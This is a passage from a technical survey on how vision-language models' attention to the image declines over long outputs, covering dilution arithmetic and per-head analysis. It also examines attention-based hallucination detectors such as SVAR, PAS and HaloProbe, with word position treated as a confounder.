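Studies that track generated text separately find that it gains attention. Only one analysis reports a gain for the instruction, and it divides attention among image, instruction and system tokens, with no group for generated text. If those three shares are fractions of their own total, any loss for the image must appear as a gain for at least one of the other two. If they are fractions of all attention, the instruction did gain, which would contradict the sharp drop in attention to the instruction that *A-VL* reports for LLaVA-1.5-7B. *BOS Summary* (2026) defines "attention drift" as a shift toward generated tokens and away from both the image and the instruction, so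 the term doesn't settle whether the instruction gains.

### How much of the fall is dilution

For one head and one generated token, let V be the sum of the unnormalised weights on the image, that is, of e raised to each image token's score. Let P be the same sum for the prompt and G for the generated text. Then

$$\text{image share}=\frac{V}{V+P+G}$$

Suppose V is 20, P is 60 and G grows from 20 to 120 as the model writes. The image share halves from 20 to 10 percent. But leaving out the generated text, the image's share, V/(V+P), stays at 25 percent. This is dilution, because the added text reduces the shares of the image and the prompt in equal proportion. If V also falls to 10 while P rises to 70, the ratio drops to 12.5 percent, which means attention has moved from the image to the prompt.

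| | V | P | G | Image share | Prompt share | V/(V+P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of response | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Later, dilution only | 20 | 60 | 120 | 10% | 30% | 25% |
| Later, with a shift to the prompt | 10 | 70 | 120 | 5% | 35% | 12.5% |

In the last row, the prompt's share of all attention is still far below the 60 percent it started with, even though the prompt has gained at the image's expense. A falling prompt share therefore doesn't rule out a shift from the image to the prompt. A rising share would be strong evidence of that shift, since dilution alone can only lower the prompt's share.

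Dilution can also produce very low image shares. If V is 20 and P is 60, the image share falls to 0.04 when G reaches 420, while the ratio of image to prompt stays the same. An answer that follows a long chain of reasoning could therefore have an image share as low as R1-Onevision's without any shift toward the prompt.

A study needs no further measurements to calculate the ratio if it has separate attention shares for the image and the generated text. The prompt receives the remaining attention, so V/(V+P) equals the image share divided by one minus the generated-text share. The two curves that Sammani and Deligiannis plot would be enough, at least for the average over heads.

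Many papers give dilution as the explanation without making this comparison. Yang and colleagues argue that, for a fixed query, each new text token adds a positive term to the denominator. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) makes the same argument by setting a sum over a fixed set of image tokens against a sum over the growing text. Both arguments are correct, but they show only what would happen if V and P stayed the same. Each new token has its own query, so V and P change throughout the response.

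A cruder version of the argument uses only the number of tokens. In *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2026) note that the average attention weight in a sequence of n tokens is 1/n. They infer that the image's share of attention tends to shrink roughly as the number of image tokens divided by n, unless attention becomes increasingly concentrated on the image. Their curve for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on mathematics problems does decline, but it covers only attention to the image, so it can't show which text gained attention.

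Token counts are a poor guide to how much the image's share of attention falls as a caption grows, so any estimate of this dilution has to use the actual attention weights. If every token got equal weight, the prompt had 60 tokens and the caption grew to 120, the image's share would fall from 0.91 to 0.76 (16 percent) in LLaVA-1.5, which has 576 image tokens, and from 0.35 to 0.15 (57 percent) in InstructBLIP, which has 32. Yang and colleagues measured the opposite order, with a fall of at least 53 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and 26 percent in InstructBLIP.

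The early peak in reasoning chains is also hard to explain by dilution. If V and P stayed constant while G grew, the image share would fall from the first token onward in every head, and so in the average. Where the share rises before its peak, V must have grown relative to P and G combined. This may be because a chain begins with a stock phrase before it describes the picture.

IKOD, Yang and colleagues' method for reducing hallucination, also tests whether competing text matters. At each step, it takes the text that follows the image in the sequence and selects the 40 percent of its tokens that attended least to the image. It assigns every other token in this text to the nearest selected one, then replaces each group's keys and values with their averages. This turns a hundred text tokens into forty and leaves the image tokens unchanged. For any fixed query, a merged token's score is the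 average of its group's scores, and e raised to that average is never more than the average of e raised to each score. The text's total therefore shrinks, and the image's share of attention rises.

Applying this to captions the models had already written raised the image share late in the captions from 13.8 to 21.5 percent, above the 17.9 percent that the unmodified models had early on. Reducing the competition is therefore enough to reverse the average decline, although this doesn't prove that competition caused all of it.

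IKOD then adds the prediction from the compressed text to the ordinary one. Averaged over the eight models, CHAIR_i fell from 10.1 to 8.0 percent. Compressing only the instruction left it at 10.3, while compressing only the generated text brought it to 7.9, which again suggests that generated text is what mainly competes with the image for attention in long captions. But averaging keys and values also blurs what the model has written, so CHAIR_i could have fallen because the text influenced the prediction less, and the image's higher share of attention could be a by-product.

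### Why the ratio has to be taken per head

The argument from V/(V+P) holds for a single head. When attention is averaged over heads, the ratio can fall even if it is constant in each head, because added text may draw more attention away from the image and prompt in some heads than in others. This can happen if head A attends mostly to the image and recent text, while head B attends mostly to the prompt and the first few words of the response and ignores everything written later.

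| | Image | Prompt | Generated text | Image ÷ (image + prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, early | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Head A, late | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Head B, early and late | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average, early | 0.225 | 0.275 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Average, late | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.33 |

No head has changed how it divides attention between the image and the prompt, even though the averages make it look as if attention has moved from the image to the prompt. Researchers who store weights for every head can avoid this problem by calculating the ratio of image to prompt attention in each head and reporting how many heads show a fall.

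### Distance from the image

As the response grows, the image also gets further from the token the model is writing. The LLaVA, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP models in the IKOD comparison mark position with rotary position embedding, or RoPE, and the Qwen models use a version of it with separate coordinates for time and space. In the basic method, the model rotates each query and key, two dimensions at a time, by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance Δ between the two tokens:

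$$\text{score}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_j r_j\cos(\theta_j\Delta+\varphi_j)$$

Each pair of dimensions j rotates at its own fixed speed θ, while r and φ depend on the content of the query and key. If the φ are all close to zero, the terms reinforce each other at short distances and increasingly cancel as the distance grows, so the score tends to decline, which is often called the long-term decay of RoPE. This decline isn't guaranteed, because other values of φ can put the highest score at a greater distance, and the slowest pairs hardly change over a few hundred tokens.

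The image and the prompt get farther from the current token at the same rate, so V/(V+P) may not reveal the effect of distance. In the example, suppose distance lowers every image and prompt score by 0.5, which multiplies V and P by 0.61. With G at 120, the image share is now 7.2 percent, compared with 10 percent from dilution alone, but the ratio is still 25 percent. A constant ratio therefore shows that the image has lost nothing to the prompt, but not that added text explains the whole fall in the image share.

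Teacher forcing could separate the effect of distance from that of the amount of competing text. A researcher would keep the text identical and change only the position numbers of the generated tokens. IKOD's compression changes both distance and the amount of text in the LLaVA, InternVL3 and InstructBLIP models, where the current token takes its position number from the shortened sequence. In the Qwen models, the current token keeps its original coordinates, so comparing the two groups would give some indication of how much distance matters.

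### A changing mix of words and responses

Attention to the image also varies with the kind of word. IKOD groups text tokens around those that attend least to the image. Of these central tokens, 55.6 percent were function words and punctuation, and only 4.2 percent were correct object nouns. Suppose object words always have an image share of 0.20 and all other words 0.08. If object words make up 30 percent of the beginning of a caption and 10 percent of the end, the average image share falls from 0.116 to 0.092, or by about a fifth, even though the share for each kind of word stays the same.

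The subject of the text also changes over a reasoning chain. Jin and colleagues divided chains into ten equal segments and had GPT-4.1 mark where the model reconsidered the image ("Let me double-check the image") and where it reconsidered its argument. Remarks about the image became steadily rarer, while remarks about the argument peaked around the middle. A model that reads a diagram first and then calculates, which is a sensible order for many problems, would produce much the same pattern and a decline in image attention. A fairer comparison would match early and late words of the same kind.

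The set of responses being averaged can also change along a curve. Sammani and Deligiannis line up responses by token position and include every position that at least 20 percent of them reach, so the end of the curve averages only the longest responses. If those have less image attention from the start, perhaps because they answer different kinds of question, the average would fall even if image attention didn't fall within any single response. Comparing early and late parts of the same response avoids this problem.

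### A controlled measurement on charts

*Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) uses a task that avoids several of these problems. Five models listed the data points in 175 real and 300 synthetic scientific charts. The output is mostly coordinates in a fixed format, so the mix of words hardly changes. Each coordinate refers to a place in the picture that one can check, and the comparisons are within the same chart.

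A point counted as correct if its distance from a true point was at most 2 percent of the axis range. On real scatter plots, the share of correct points fell from the first quarter of the output to the last in every model, for example from 61.4 to 49.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Luna and from 50.3 to 27.9 percent in Qwen3.8 Flash. Part of this drop is due to gaps in the human annotations. On synthetic charts, where all the true points are known, the share fell by 4.9 to 9.5 percentage points.

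The models wrote out the points from left to right, so the later ones might have been less accurate only because the right side of the charts was harder to read. Goel and colleagues tested this by mirroring the synthetic charts, which moved the same points from the end of the output to the beginning. On charts with a single data series, a point was 5.8 to 23.9 percentage points less likely to be correct when a model wrote it late rather than early. Mirroring also moves points to the other side of the picture, so the test doesn't completely isolate the effect of order, but it makes it unlikely that differences in difficulty explain the whole decline.

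Goel and colleagues measured attention in one of the five models, a version of Gemma 4 31B that they had trained further on charts. They averaged over the heads of its ten full-attention layers and left out the local layers. In all 50 real charts, attention to the image fell over the output and attention to generated text rose. To check for dilution, they also measured attention to the image relative to attention to the prompt, which fell in 38 of the 50 charts. If rises and falls were equally likely, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

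In 38 of the charts, the added text doesn't seem to account for the whole decline, while in the other 12 it might. The count shows only the direction of the change, so dilution could cause a tenth of the decline or nine tenths. Because the figures are averages over attention heads, dilution that differs between heads could also have produced some of the 38 results.

In this model, image attention and accuracy both decline as the output grows. But among points at the same position in the output, image attention did not distinguish correct points from wrong ones. The difference was 0.1 percentage points, well within what chance would produce.

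Attention did change when the output broke down, with the model no longer following the chart and instead copying an earlier series or inventing an evenly spaced grid of points. Goel and colleagues compared the points just before and after such a breakdown in 24 synthetic charts, within the same stretch of 50 points. After the breakdown began, the image received 5.8 percentage points less attention and generated text received 7.3 points more. The difference was in the expected direction in 22 of the charts. Some of it reflects the general decline in attention to the image over the course of the output. A model also has to attend to its earlier text to copy it, so the change in attention may be part of the copying rather than its cause.

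Another experiment tested whether more text is harmful in itself. The researchers wrote the beginning of the fine-tuned model's answer for it, using 20, 50, 150 or 200 correct points, and let it continue from the same place in the chart. If text dilutes attention to the image, the image's share should be lower after 200 points than after 20. Yet accuracy on the next 50 points showed no sign of a decline, at 56.7, 56.8, 58.9 and 58.0 percent. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 4.4 percentage points per 100 points of earlier text to a gain of 6.4. That range includes the loss of 2.8 percentage points found for the same model on the mirrored charts, so a modest effect of text length remains possible.

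## Using low attention to the image as a warning of hallucination

When a model describes an everyday photograph, it tends to attend less to the image when it names an object that isn't there than when it names one that is. Several detectors use this difference to flag suspect words. The simplest adds up attention to the image over the middle layers, and it ranks a hallucinated word as more suspicious than a correct one about three times in four. Detectors that learn a separate weight for every attention head do so about nine times in ten. Nearly all of this evidence comes from captions, and much of it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that low attention and errors are both more common late in a response.

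### Building a detector

Researchers have a model describe a few thousand photographs. They find the object words in the captions and use CHAIR to label each one as correct or hallucinated. A program then computes a score for each word from the attention weights and flags the word if the score crosses a threshold. The researchers use the labels to choose the threshold and measure performance, so the finished detector needs only the model's attention weights.

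The idea goes back to Jiang and colleagues, who proposed the summed visual attention ratio, or SVAR, in 2024. For LLaVA-1.5, it averages the visual attention ratio over the H heads of each layer and adds up the averages for layers 5 to 18:

$$\text{SVAR}_{5-18}(y)=\sum_{\ell=5}^{18}\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\text{VAR}^{(\ell,h)}(y)$$

Suppose that layer 5 has only four heads and that their ratios for "microwave" are 0.02, 0.04, 0.22 and 0.08. The layer's average is 0.09. If the averages for the 14 layers are 0.09, 0.08, 0.07, 0.10, 0.09, 0.11, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.09, 0.07, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.06, the word's SVAR is 1.20. A low SVAR may signal a hallucination, so a detector might flag every word below 1.30.

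| Word | SVAR | Label | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| oven | 1.80 | correct | no |
| sink | 1.55 | correct | no |
| refrigerator | 1.10 | correct | yes |
| microwave | 1.20 | hallucinated | yes |

The detector correctly flags the microwave but wrongly flags the refrigerator. It ranks the microwave as more suspicious than two of the three correct words, so the AUROC is 0.67. The microwave is second in the ranking, so the AUPRC is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Lowering the threshold to 1.15 would leave only the refrigerator flagged.

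### How well SVAR separates the words

Jiang and colleagues chose the layers based on what the model does in them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image stays high from layer 5 to layer 26, but the logit lens turns image tokens into words that match their patches only from about layer 19. They infer that layers 5 to 18 carry visual information to the word the model is about to write, and that layers 19 to 26 interpret it.

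On their captions, SVAR averaged 1.70 for correct objects and 1.25 for hallucinated ones. It detected hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.74. The average precision was higher, at 0.88, but it treats correct objects as the class to find. Because 70 percent of the objects were correct, guessing would give an average precision of 0.70.

The significance test also implies that the averages of the two groups are about 0.9 standard deviations apart, so the groups overlap considerably. Two bell curves of equal width that far apart give an AUROC of 0.74, which matches the measured value. With such curves, a threshold that leaves 90 percent of the correct words unflagged flags only about 35 percent of the hallucinated ones.

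The same calculation works for the other three models they tested. The table gives SVAR as an average share per layer.

| Model | Layers | Image share, correct | Image share, hallucinated | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 5–18 | 12.1% | 8.9% | 0.90 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 5–18 | 10.7% | 7.6% | 0.92 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 3–14 | 18.8% | 13.9% | 0.81 |
| Shikra-7B | 3–13 | 53.3% | 49.4% | 0.63 |

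A hallucinated word in Shikra gets more than twice as much image attention as a correct word in any of the other models. A threshold set for one model therefore does not work for another, and each model also needs its own range of layers. Jiang and colleagues suggest that SVAR works less well on Shikra because the model's attention to the image is extremely high in nearly every layer.

### Attention to the text already written

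Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, measure the competing text instead. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the attention that goes to generated tokens, averaged over the heads of one layer, and treats high values as suspicious:

$$\text{PAS}(y_k)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j\in G}A^{(\ell,h)}(k,j)$$

G is the set of tokens generated before the object word y_k. By default, the score uses the first layer, which gave the best results. The tests used captions of 5,000 photographs from MSCOCO and 5,823 from Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 object categories, and the models LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra.

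PAS reached an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR and 0.674 for the entropy of the model's next-word prediction, a common measure of uncertainty. Most of its lead over SVAR comes from Shikra, where PAS scored 0.845 on MSCOCO and SVAR scored 0.719. SVAR did better for MiniGPT-4 on MSCOCO, scoring 0.880 to PAS's 0.856. The result for PAS on LLaVA-1.5 hardly changed when the model picked its words by other methods, such as random sampling.

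In the same comparison, SVAR has an AUROC of 0.815 for LLaVA-1.5-7B on MSCOCO, while Jiang and colleagues reported 0.74 for the same model and the same request for a detailed description. The two studies used different samples of photographs, and differences in how they matched words to objects may also matter. Because the gap is so large, AUROCs from separate papers are a poor basis for ranking detectors.

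Hoang-Xuan and colleagues believe that high attention to earlier text is a sign that the model is working differently, inferring new objects from what it has already written. Their comparison of attention in the first layer suggests a simpler explanation. The table gives the AUROC on MSCOCO for attention to each group of tokens, where low attention is treated as a warning of hallucination for every group except generated text.

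| Attention in the first layer to | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | Shikra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated text | 0.842 | 0.856 | 0.845 |
| Instruction | 0.839 | 0.857 | 0.845 |
| Image | 0.841 | 0.853 | 0.770 |
| Start token | 0.831 | 0.854 | 0.821 |

In LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, low attention to the instruction or even to the start token works about as well as a warning of hallucination as low attention to the image. Dilution would produce this pattern, since it lowers every share except that of the generated text. The choice of the first layer also suggests dilution. Tokens have not yet exchanged information when they enter that layer, so its weights can't reflect anything the model later computes about the image, but they do depend on how much text there is.

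Hoang-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed total makes the four scores correlate. They argue that attention to generated text is the more direct signal because it averages 0.848 over the three models, compared with 0.821 for attention to the image. Nearly all of that gap comes from one model, Shikra. AdaIAT, a method for reducing hallucinations, starts from the opposite finding, that models attend more to generated text when the objects they name are correct. Position is an equally serious problem for image attention. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual gap between correct and hallucinated objects mostly disappears or reverses when one compares words at the same position.

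Hoang-Xuan and colleagues also tested dependence on the image without using attention. They kept the words of a caption fixed and swapped the photograph for others, one for each object category in the dataset. They compared the model's average raw score (logit) for the object word over these photographs with its score for the original. For example, if "oven" averages 6 with the other photographs and scores 12 with the original, the word depends on the picture, whereas "microwave" hardly does if it averages 9 and scores 9.5.

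A small difference predicted hallucination with an average AUROC of 0.822. This is direct evidence that many hallucinated objects depend little on the particular photograph. It doesn't show that PAS is high for the same words, since two scores can predict errors while flagging different ones. The swap requires 80 extra runs of the model for each MSCOCO word, so they prefer the attention score.

### Weighting attention by its effect

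A large attention weight may have little effect on the next word. Relative image relevancy is meant to correct for this by using gradients, which measure how much the score of the predicted word would change if a weight changed slightly. The underlying method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages the results over heads. A weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 4 therefore counts for more (0.20) than a weight of 0.20 with a gradient of 0.5 (0.10).

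The method then combines the layers, so that the image also gets credit for content that reached the word through text tokens. The result is a relevancy R for every token in the sequence, and the score is the part that belongs to the image:

$$R_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{image}}R_i}{\sum_{j\in\text{all}}R_j}$$

Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, measured relative image relevancy, a gradient-based score, in InstructBLIP's descriptions of images from AMBER, a benchmark that lists the objects in each picture and those a model is likely to invent. Hallucinated words scored markedly lower than correct ones. But the score also fell as the text grew longer, and hallucinated words came later, so using gradients doesn't separate the effect of hallucination from that of position.

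In another test, they gave InstructBLIP a black canvas, and fewer than 10 percent of the image tokens received more than half of the image's relevancy. The same concentration appeared with other meaningless pictures. Any total over the image is therefore hard to interpret, because some of the relevancy counted as use of the image occurs whatever the picture shows.

### Keeping the heads separate

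Averaging over heads discards much of the information. Jiang and colleagues trained a small neural network on the visual attention ratios of individual heads, using 80 percent of their labelled words for training and the rest for testing. With layers 5 to 18, the network reached an AUROC of 0.902, compared with 0.74 for the sum. With layers 0 to 4, it reached 0.896, so the signal is not confined to the layers they consider crucial for transferring visual information.

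Attention to the image often rises and falls together across heads. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in MiniGPT-4's captions for 500 MSCOCO photographs, every head gave the image significantly more attention at correct object words than at hallucinated ones. But dilution also lowers the image's share of attention in every head as the caption grows, so hallucinated words could show this pattern only because they come later.

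Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature*, found that attention to the start token, by contrast, was higher for hallucinated objects in 455 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B and lower in the other 569. Averaging the heads can hide these differences completely. Suppose a hallucination raises the start token's share of attention from 0.49 to 0.53 in one head and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.46 in another. The average is 0.495 in both cases, but subtracting the second head from the first gives −0.01 for the correct word and 0.07 for the hallucinated one.

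Their detector learns such combinations from the data. For each object word, it uses every head's attention to the image and to the start token, plus three measures of the model's confidence, for a total of 2,051 numbers in LLaVA-1.5-7B. A logistic regression assigns positive or negative weights to these numbers, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Yang, Liu and colleagues call the resulting pattern a grounding signature.

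| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Start-token attention, average over all heads | 0.504 |
| Confidence measures | 0.704 |
| Image attention, average over all heads | 0.811 |
| Best single head | 0.826 |
| Best single layer | 0.897 |
| All heads with signed weights | 0.935 |

Across six models from the LLaVA, Qwen, InstructBLIP and Shikra families, the signature scored between 0.927 and 0.939, although each model needed its own weights. Position and object category alone gave an AUROC of 0.794. The signature still reached 0.882 when Yang, Liu and colleagues compared only words with similar positions and categories, so position explains some of its success but far from all of it.

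They also tested whether the heads respond to visual evidence. For 180 correctly named objects, they masked the object in the photograph and compared the effect with that of masking an equal area elsewhere, keeping the caption fixed. In one head, masking the object lowered attention to the image from 0.264 to 0.206, and most of the freed attention went to the start token. In another, attention to the image didn't change, but 0.127 moved away from the start token, mostly to the object word. The two heads respond in opposite ways, which supports using signed weights. The experiment shows that removing evidence changes attention, but not that the change in attention causes the model to write a wrong word.

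A token can attend to the object word only once that word is in the text, so the detector checks a word the model has just written. The system built on the detector deletes a suspicious word and has the model continue differently. Yang, Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would accept 90 percent of correct objects, then applied it without retraining to 4,500 photographs from NoCaps, another captioning dataset. The share of captions that named an object known to be absent fell from 8.90 to 7.89 percent.

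### Signs before the wrong word

Other methods look for warning signs in the text that precedes an error. In *OPERA*, which predates SVAR, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) observed that many hallucinations come after a point where later tokens all attend strongly to one earlier token, often a full stop or a quotation mark. This appears as a bright column in the attention matrix. They suppose that the model uses such tokens as summaries of the preceding text, and that details of the image get lost when later words rely on the summary.

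OPERA measures the pattern within a window of recently generated tokens. For each token c in the window, it multiplies together the attention weights ω that c receives from itself and every later token, each scaled up by a constant σ, and takes the highest product:

$$\phi=\max_{c}\prod_{i=c}^{t-1}\sigma\,\omega_{i,c}$$

With σ = 4, a full stop that receives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 scores 2 × 1.6 × 2 = 6.4. A word that receives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 scores about 0.13. The product is high only if all the later tokens attend to the same token.

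Hallucinations often began within ten tokens of such a column. On 5,000 MSCOCO photographs, Huang and colleagues also found that CHAIR scores rose with the number of summary tokens already in the text. But later parts of a caption have more full stops before them, so this rise could be another effect of position. A column also needs several rows to become visible, and by then the model may already have written the wrong word. OPERA deals with this by going back to the summary token and choosing a different continuation.

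In *SAGE*, Shukla and Kira (2026) use similar tokens as checkpoints. They report that 88.4 percent of hallucination errors in their analysis of MSCOCO and HalluBench occur within five tokens after an attention sink. SAGE takes its checkpoints from a fixed list of punctuation marks and conjunctions such as "and", rather than measuring which tokens attract attention while the model writes. At each checkpoint, it compares where the model attends in the image with a gradient-based map of the regions that influenced the model's words.

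The 88.4 percent figure should be compared with the same figure for correct objects. In "The kitchen has an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a microwave", the last three objects each come two words after a comma or "and", and two of them are correct. If most correct objects also closely follow such tokens, the tokens are convenient places to check a caption but poor predictors of errors.

*HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on the whole run of words before each object named in a caption. The study labelled captions of 5,000 MSCOCO photographs and recorded attention to the image, the prompt and the generated text, and how widely that attention spread. The detector's AUROC was 0.913 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.905 for InternVL3.5-8B. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it caught 86.4 percent of the runs that led to a hallucination and wrongly flagged 12.9 percent of the others.

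Those rates and the reported accuracy imply that about half of the test cases were hallucinations. If only one object in ten were hallucinated, 43 percent of the flags would be correct at the same rates. The selection of cases may also help the detector. Hu and colleagues left out every correct object that came after the first hallucination in a caption, because the text might already have gone wrong, but they kept later hallucinations. This removes many of the correct words late in captions, which makes a word's position a better predictor of hallucination.

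Hu and colleagues' results show how much the direction of an attention signal depends on the measure and the model. They found less attention to generated text before hallucinations, which appears to contradict PAS. But they averaged this attention over the generated tokens, whereas PAS adds it up. If 10 earlier tokens receive 0.24 of the attention and 40 receive 0.40, the total rises while the average falls from 0.024 to 0.010. They also found more attention to the image in the middle and deep layers before hallucinations, the opposite of the pattern SVAR relies on. This difference is harder to explain, although SVAR is measured only when the model predicts the object word, and it was originally tested on older models.

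The HALMES detector switches on a correction that contrasts the model's prediction with one designed to bring out hallucinations. The correction was active for about 70 percent of the generated tokens, so the warning is far from selective, but its timing still carries some information. On 100 photographs, CHAIR_i was 12.3 percent when the detector triggered the correction and 14.6 percent when the correction was triggered equally often at random.

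### Other tasks and other errors

For most of these scores, the only evidence that they work comes from object words in captions. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested SVAR on both MSCOCO captions and the yes-or-no questions of POPE. The table shows the AUROC of SVAR and of entropy.

| Model | SVAR, captions | Entropy, captions | SVAR, POPE | Entropy, POPE |
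|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.809 | 0.726 | 0.702 | 0.811 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.742 | 0.654 | 0.701 | 0.808 |
| InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.825 | 0.624 | 0.625 | 0.832 |

In all three models, SVAR does better than entropy on captions but worse on POPE. This may be because a POPE answer comes at the start of the response, where token position can't help, or because a correct "no" concerns an object that isn't in the picture, so the model has nothing specific to attend to. The results don't distinguish between these explanations, but a developer checking yes-or-no answers would do better with entropy, which doesn't require attention weights.

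The caption tests also cover a narrow set of mistakes, because their labels usually come from lists of 80 or 20 everyday objects. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues leave attributes, relations and question answering to future work, and they warn that PAS may fail in models whose layers restrict which tokens can attend to each other. The tests also don't cover long reasoning chains, in which a model may extract the relevant information from the picture early on and make its mistake much later.

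Total attention to the image also doesn't measure where that attention falls, so a model that attends to an empty wall can score as well as one that attends to the oven. None of these detectors shows that low attention causes the errors. Testing that would require changing the attention weights while keeping the photograph and the earlier text fixed.

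## Checking whether the warning depends on the image or on word position

A detector that flags low attention to the image might work only because it picks out late words, which tend to have both less image attention and more errors. A program could find late words by counting tokens, without using the image or the model's internal states. On captions, token position predicts errors nearly as well as the simple attention scores do. Attention can add information beyond position, but how much depends on the model and on whether the detector keeps the attention heads separate.

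Researchers have known about the link between position and errors since at least 2023. *Evaluation and Analysis of Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that models hallucinated more when they could write longer responses, and more often toward the end of a response. It suggests cutting responses short.

### How position can reverse a comparison

Suppose attention to the image depends mainly on a word's position, and is slightly higher for hallucinated words than for correct words at the same position. Most correct words come early, and most hallucinated ones come late.

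| | Image attention, early words | Image attention, late words | Share of words that are early | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated | 0.32 | 0.12 | 20% | 0.16 |

Average image attention is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26 for correct words and 0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.16 for hallucinated words. Hallucinated words get more image attention than correct words at both early and late positions, but less on average. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Position is the confounder, a third factor that varies with both attention and errors and so distorts the apparent relationship between them.

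A detector that flags low attention would still look useful. If every word had exactly the attention shown for its group, a hallucinated word would have less attention than a correct one only when the hallucinated word is late and the correct one early. That happens in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of random pairs, so the AUROC would be 0.64, even though the detector would wrongly rank every pair of hallucinated and correct words at the same position. Flagging late words directly would give an AUROC of 0.80, counting ties as half.

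### The reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B

Zohrabi and colleagues found this reversal in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for MSCOCO photographs. For each object word, they took the 20 image tokens with the most attention and averaged their weights over all heads in layers 5 to 18. Across all object words, correct objects had more image attention on average than hallucinated ones. But when compared at the same position in the caption, hallucinated objects had as much image attention as correct ones, or more, for most positions.

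Zohrabi and colleagues identified a second confounder, whether the caption has already mentioned the object. The first mention of an object gets more image attention than later mentions. Captions often repeat correct objects but usually mention a hallucinated one only once, so at any given position a larger share of the hallucinated words are first mentions, which raises their average image attention. When the researchers compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between correct and hallucinated objects largely disappeared.

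Position therefore lowers average attention for hallucinated objects, while repetition raises it. With both confounders held constant, average attention in these layers is a poor indicator of whether an object is in the image, so the reversal alone is weak evidence that the model attends more to the image when it hallucinates.

Image attention also behaves differently in early and late layers, which averaging over depth hides. In the first ten layers, it falls quickly over the caption and differs little between correct and hallucinated first mentions. In the last ten, it stays fairly stable, and hallucinated first mentions sometimes get more of it. Hu and colleagues found a similar split, with more image attention before correct objects only in the early layers.

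### Training a detector without the shortcut

A detector trained on labelled captions will use word position if it helps, because position is much easier to learn from than a thousand attention heads. Leaving position out of the inputs doesn't prevent this, since the attention weights themselves change with position. HaloProbe, a detector by Zohrabi and colleagues, instead splits the problem between two networks.

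The first network estimates the chance f that an object is correct from the attention of every head, the model's confidence, and the word's position and repetition. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated words for each combination of position and repetition, which the researchers achieve by repeating examples of the rarer class. Position alone then can't predict the label, but the network can still learn what a given attention pattern means at a given position. A second, much smaller network estimates the chance g that the object is correct from position and repetition only, using the natural mix of words. Bayes' rule combines the two:

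$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{f\,g}{f\,g+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

Suppose the internal signals look suspicious, with f = 0.30. For an early word with g = 0.95, the combined estimate is 0.285/(0.285 + 0.035), or 0.89. For a late word with g = 0.60, it is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28), or 0.39. Position alone causes this difference, and because its contribution is now a separate term, g, it can be left out.

To find out what each group of inputs contributes, Zohrabi and colleagues replaced the others with random noise.

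| Inputs that HaloProbe kept | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position and repetition | 0.817 |
| Position, repetition and confidence | 0.828 |
| Attention and confidence | 0.921 |
| All | 0.935 |

Adding attention to position, repetition and confidence improves the result by more than 10 points. The third row doesn't show that position is unimportant, because position can be partly inferred from the attention weights. Testing the first network on words balanced by position gives a better measure of position's effect. The network's AUROC was 0.877 on those words, compared with 0.923 on the natural mix, so position explains part of its performance, but most of its advantage over guessing remains.

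Balanced training made almost no difference to the ranking of words. A network trained on the natural mix reached 0.876 on the same balanced test. Its accuracy was lower, at 72.5 percent compared with 77.6, so balancing seems to help mainly by improving where the threshold for flagging a word falls.

The hardest test reversed the usual order, with hallucinated words from positions 10 to 30 and correct words from positions 110 to 130. HaloProbe classified 62.3 percent of them correctly on average, compared with 52.7 percent for a network trained in the ordinary way, which is close to guessing. HaloProbe's estimate from position lowers its accuracy here because it treats early words as safe, so HaloProbe's first network might do better alone. A detector that reaches an AUROC of 0.935 on ordinary captions can still do poorly when position no longer helps.

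### Counting tokens as a baseline

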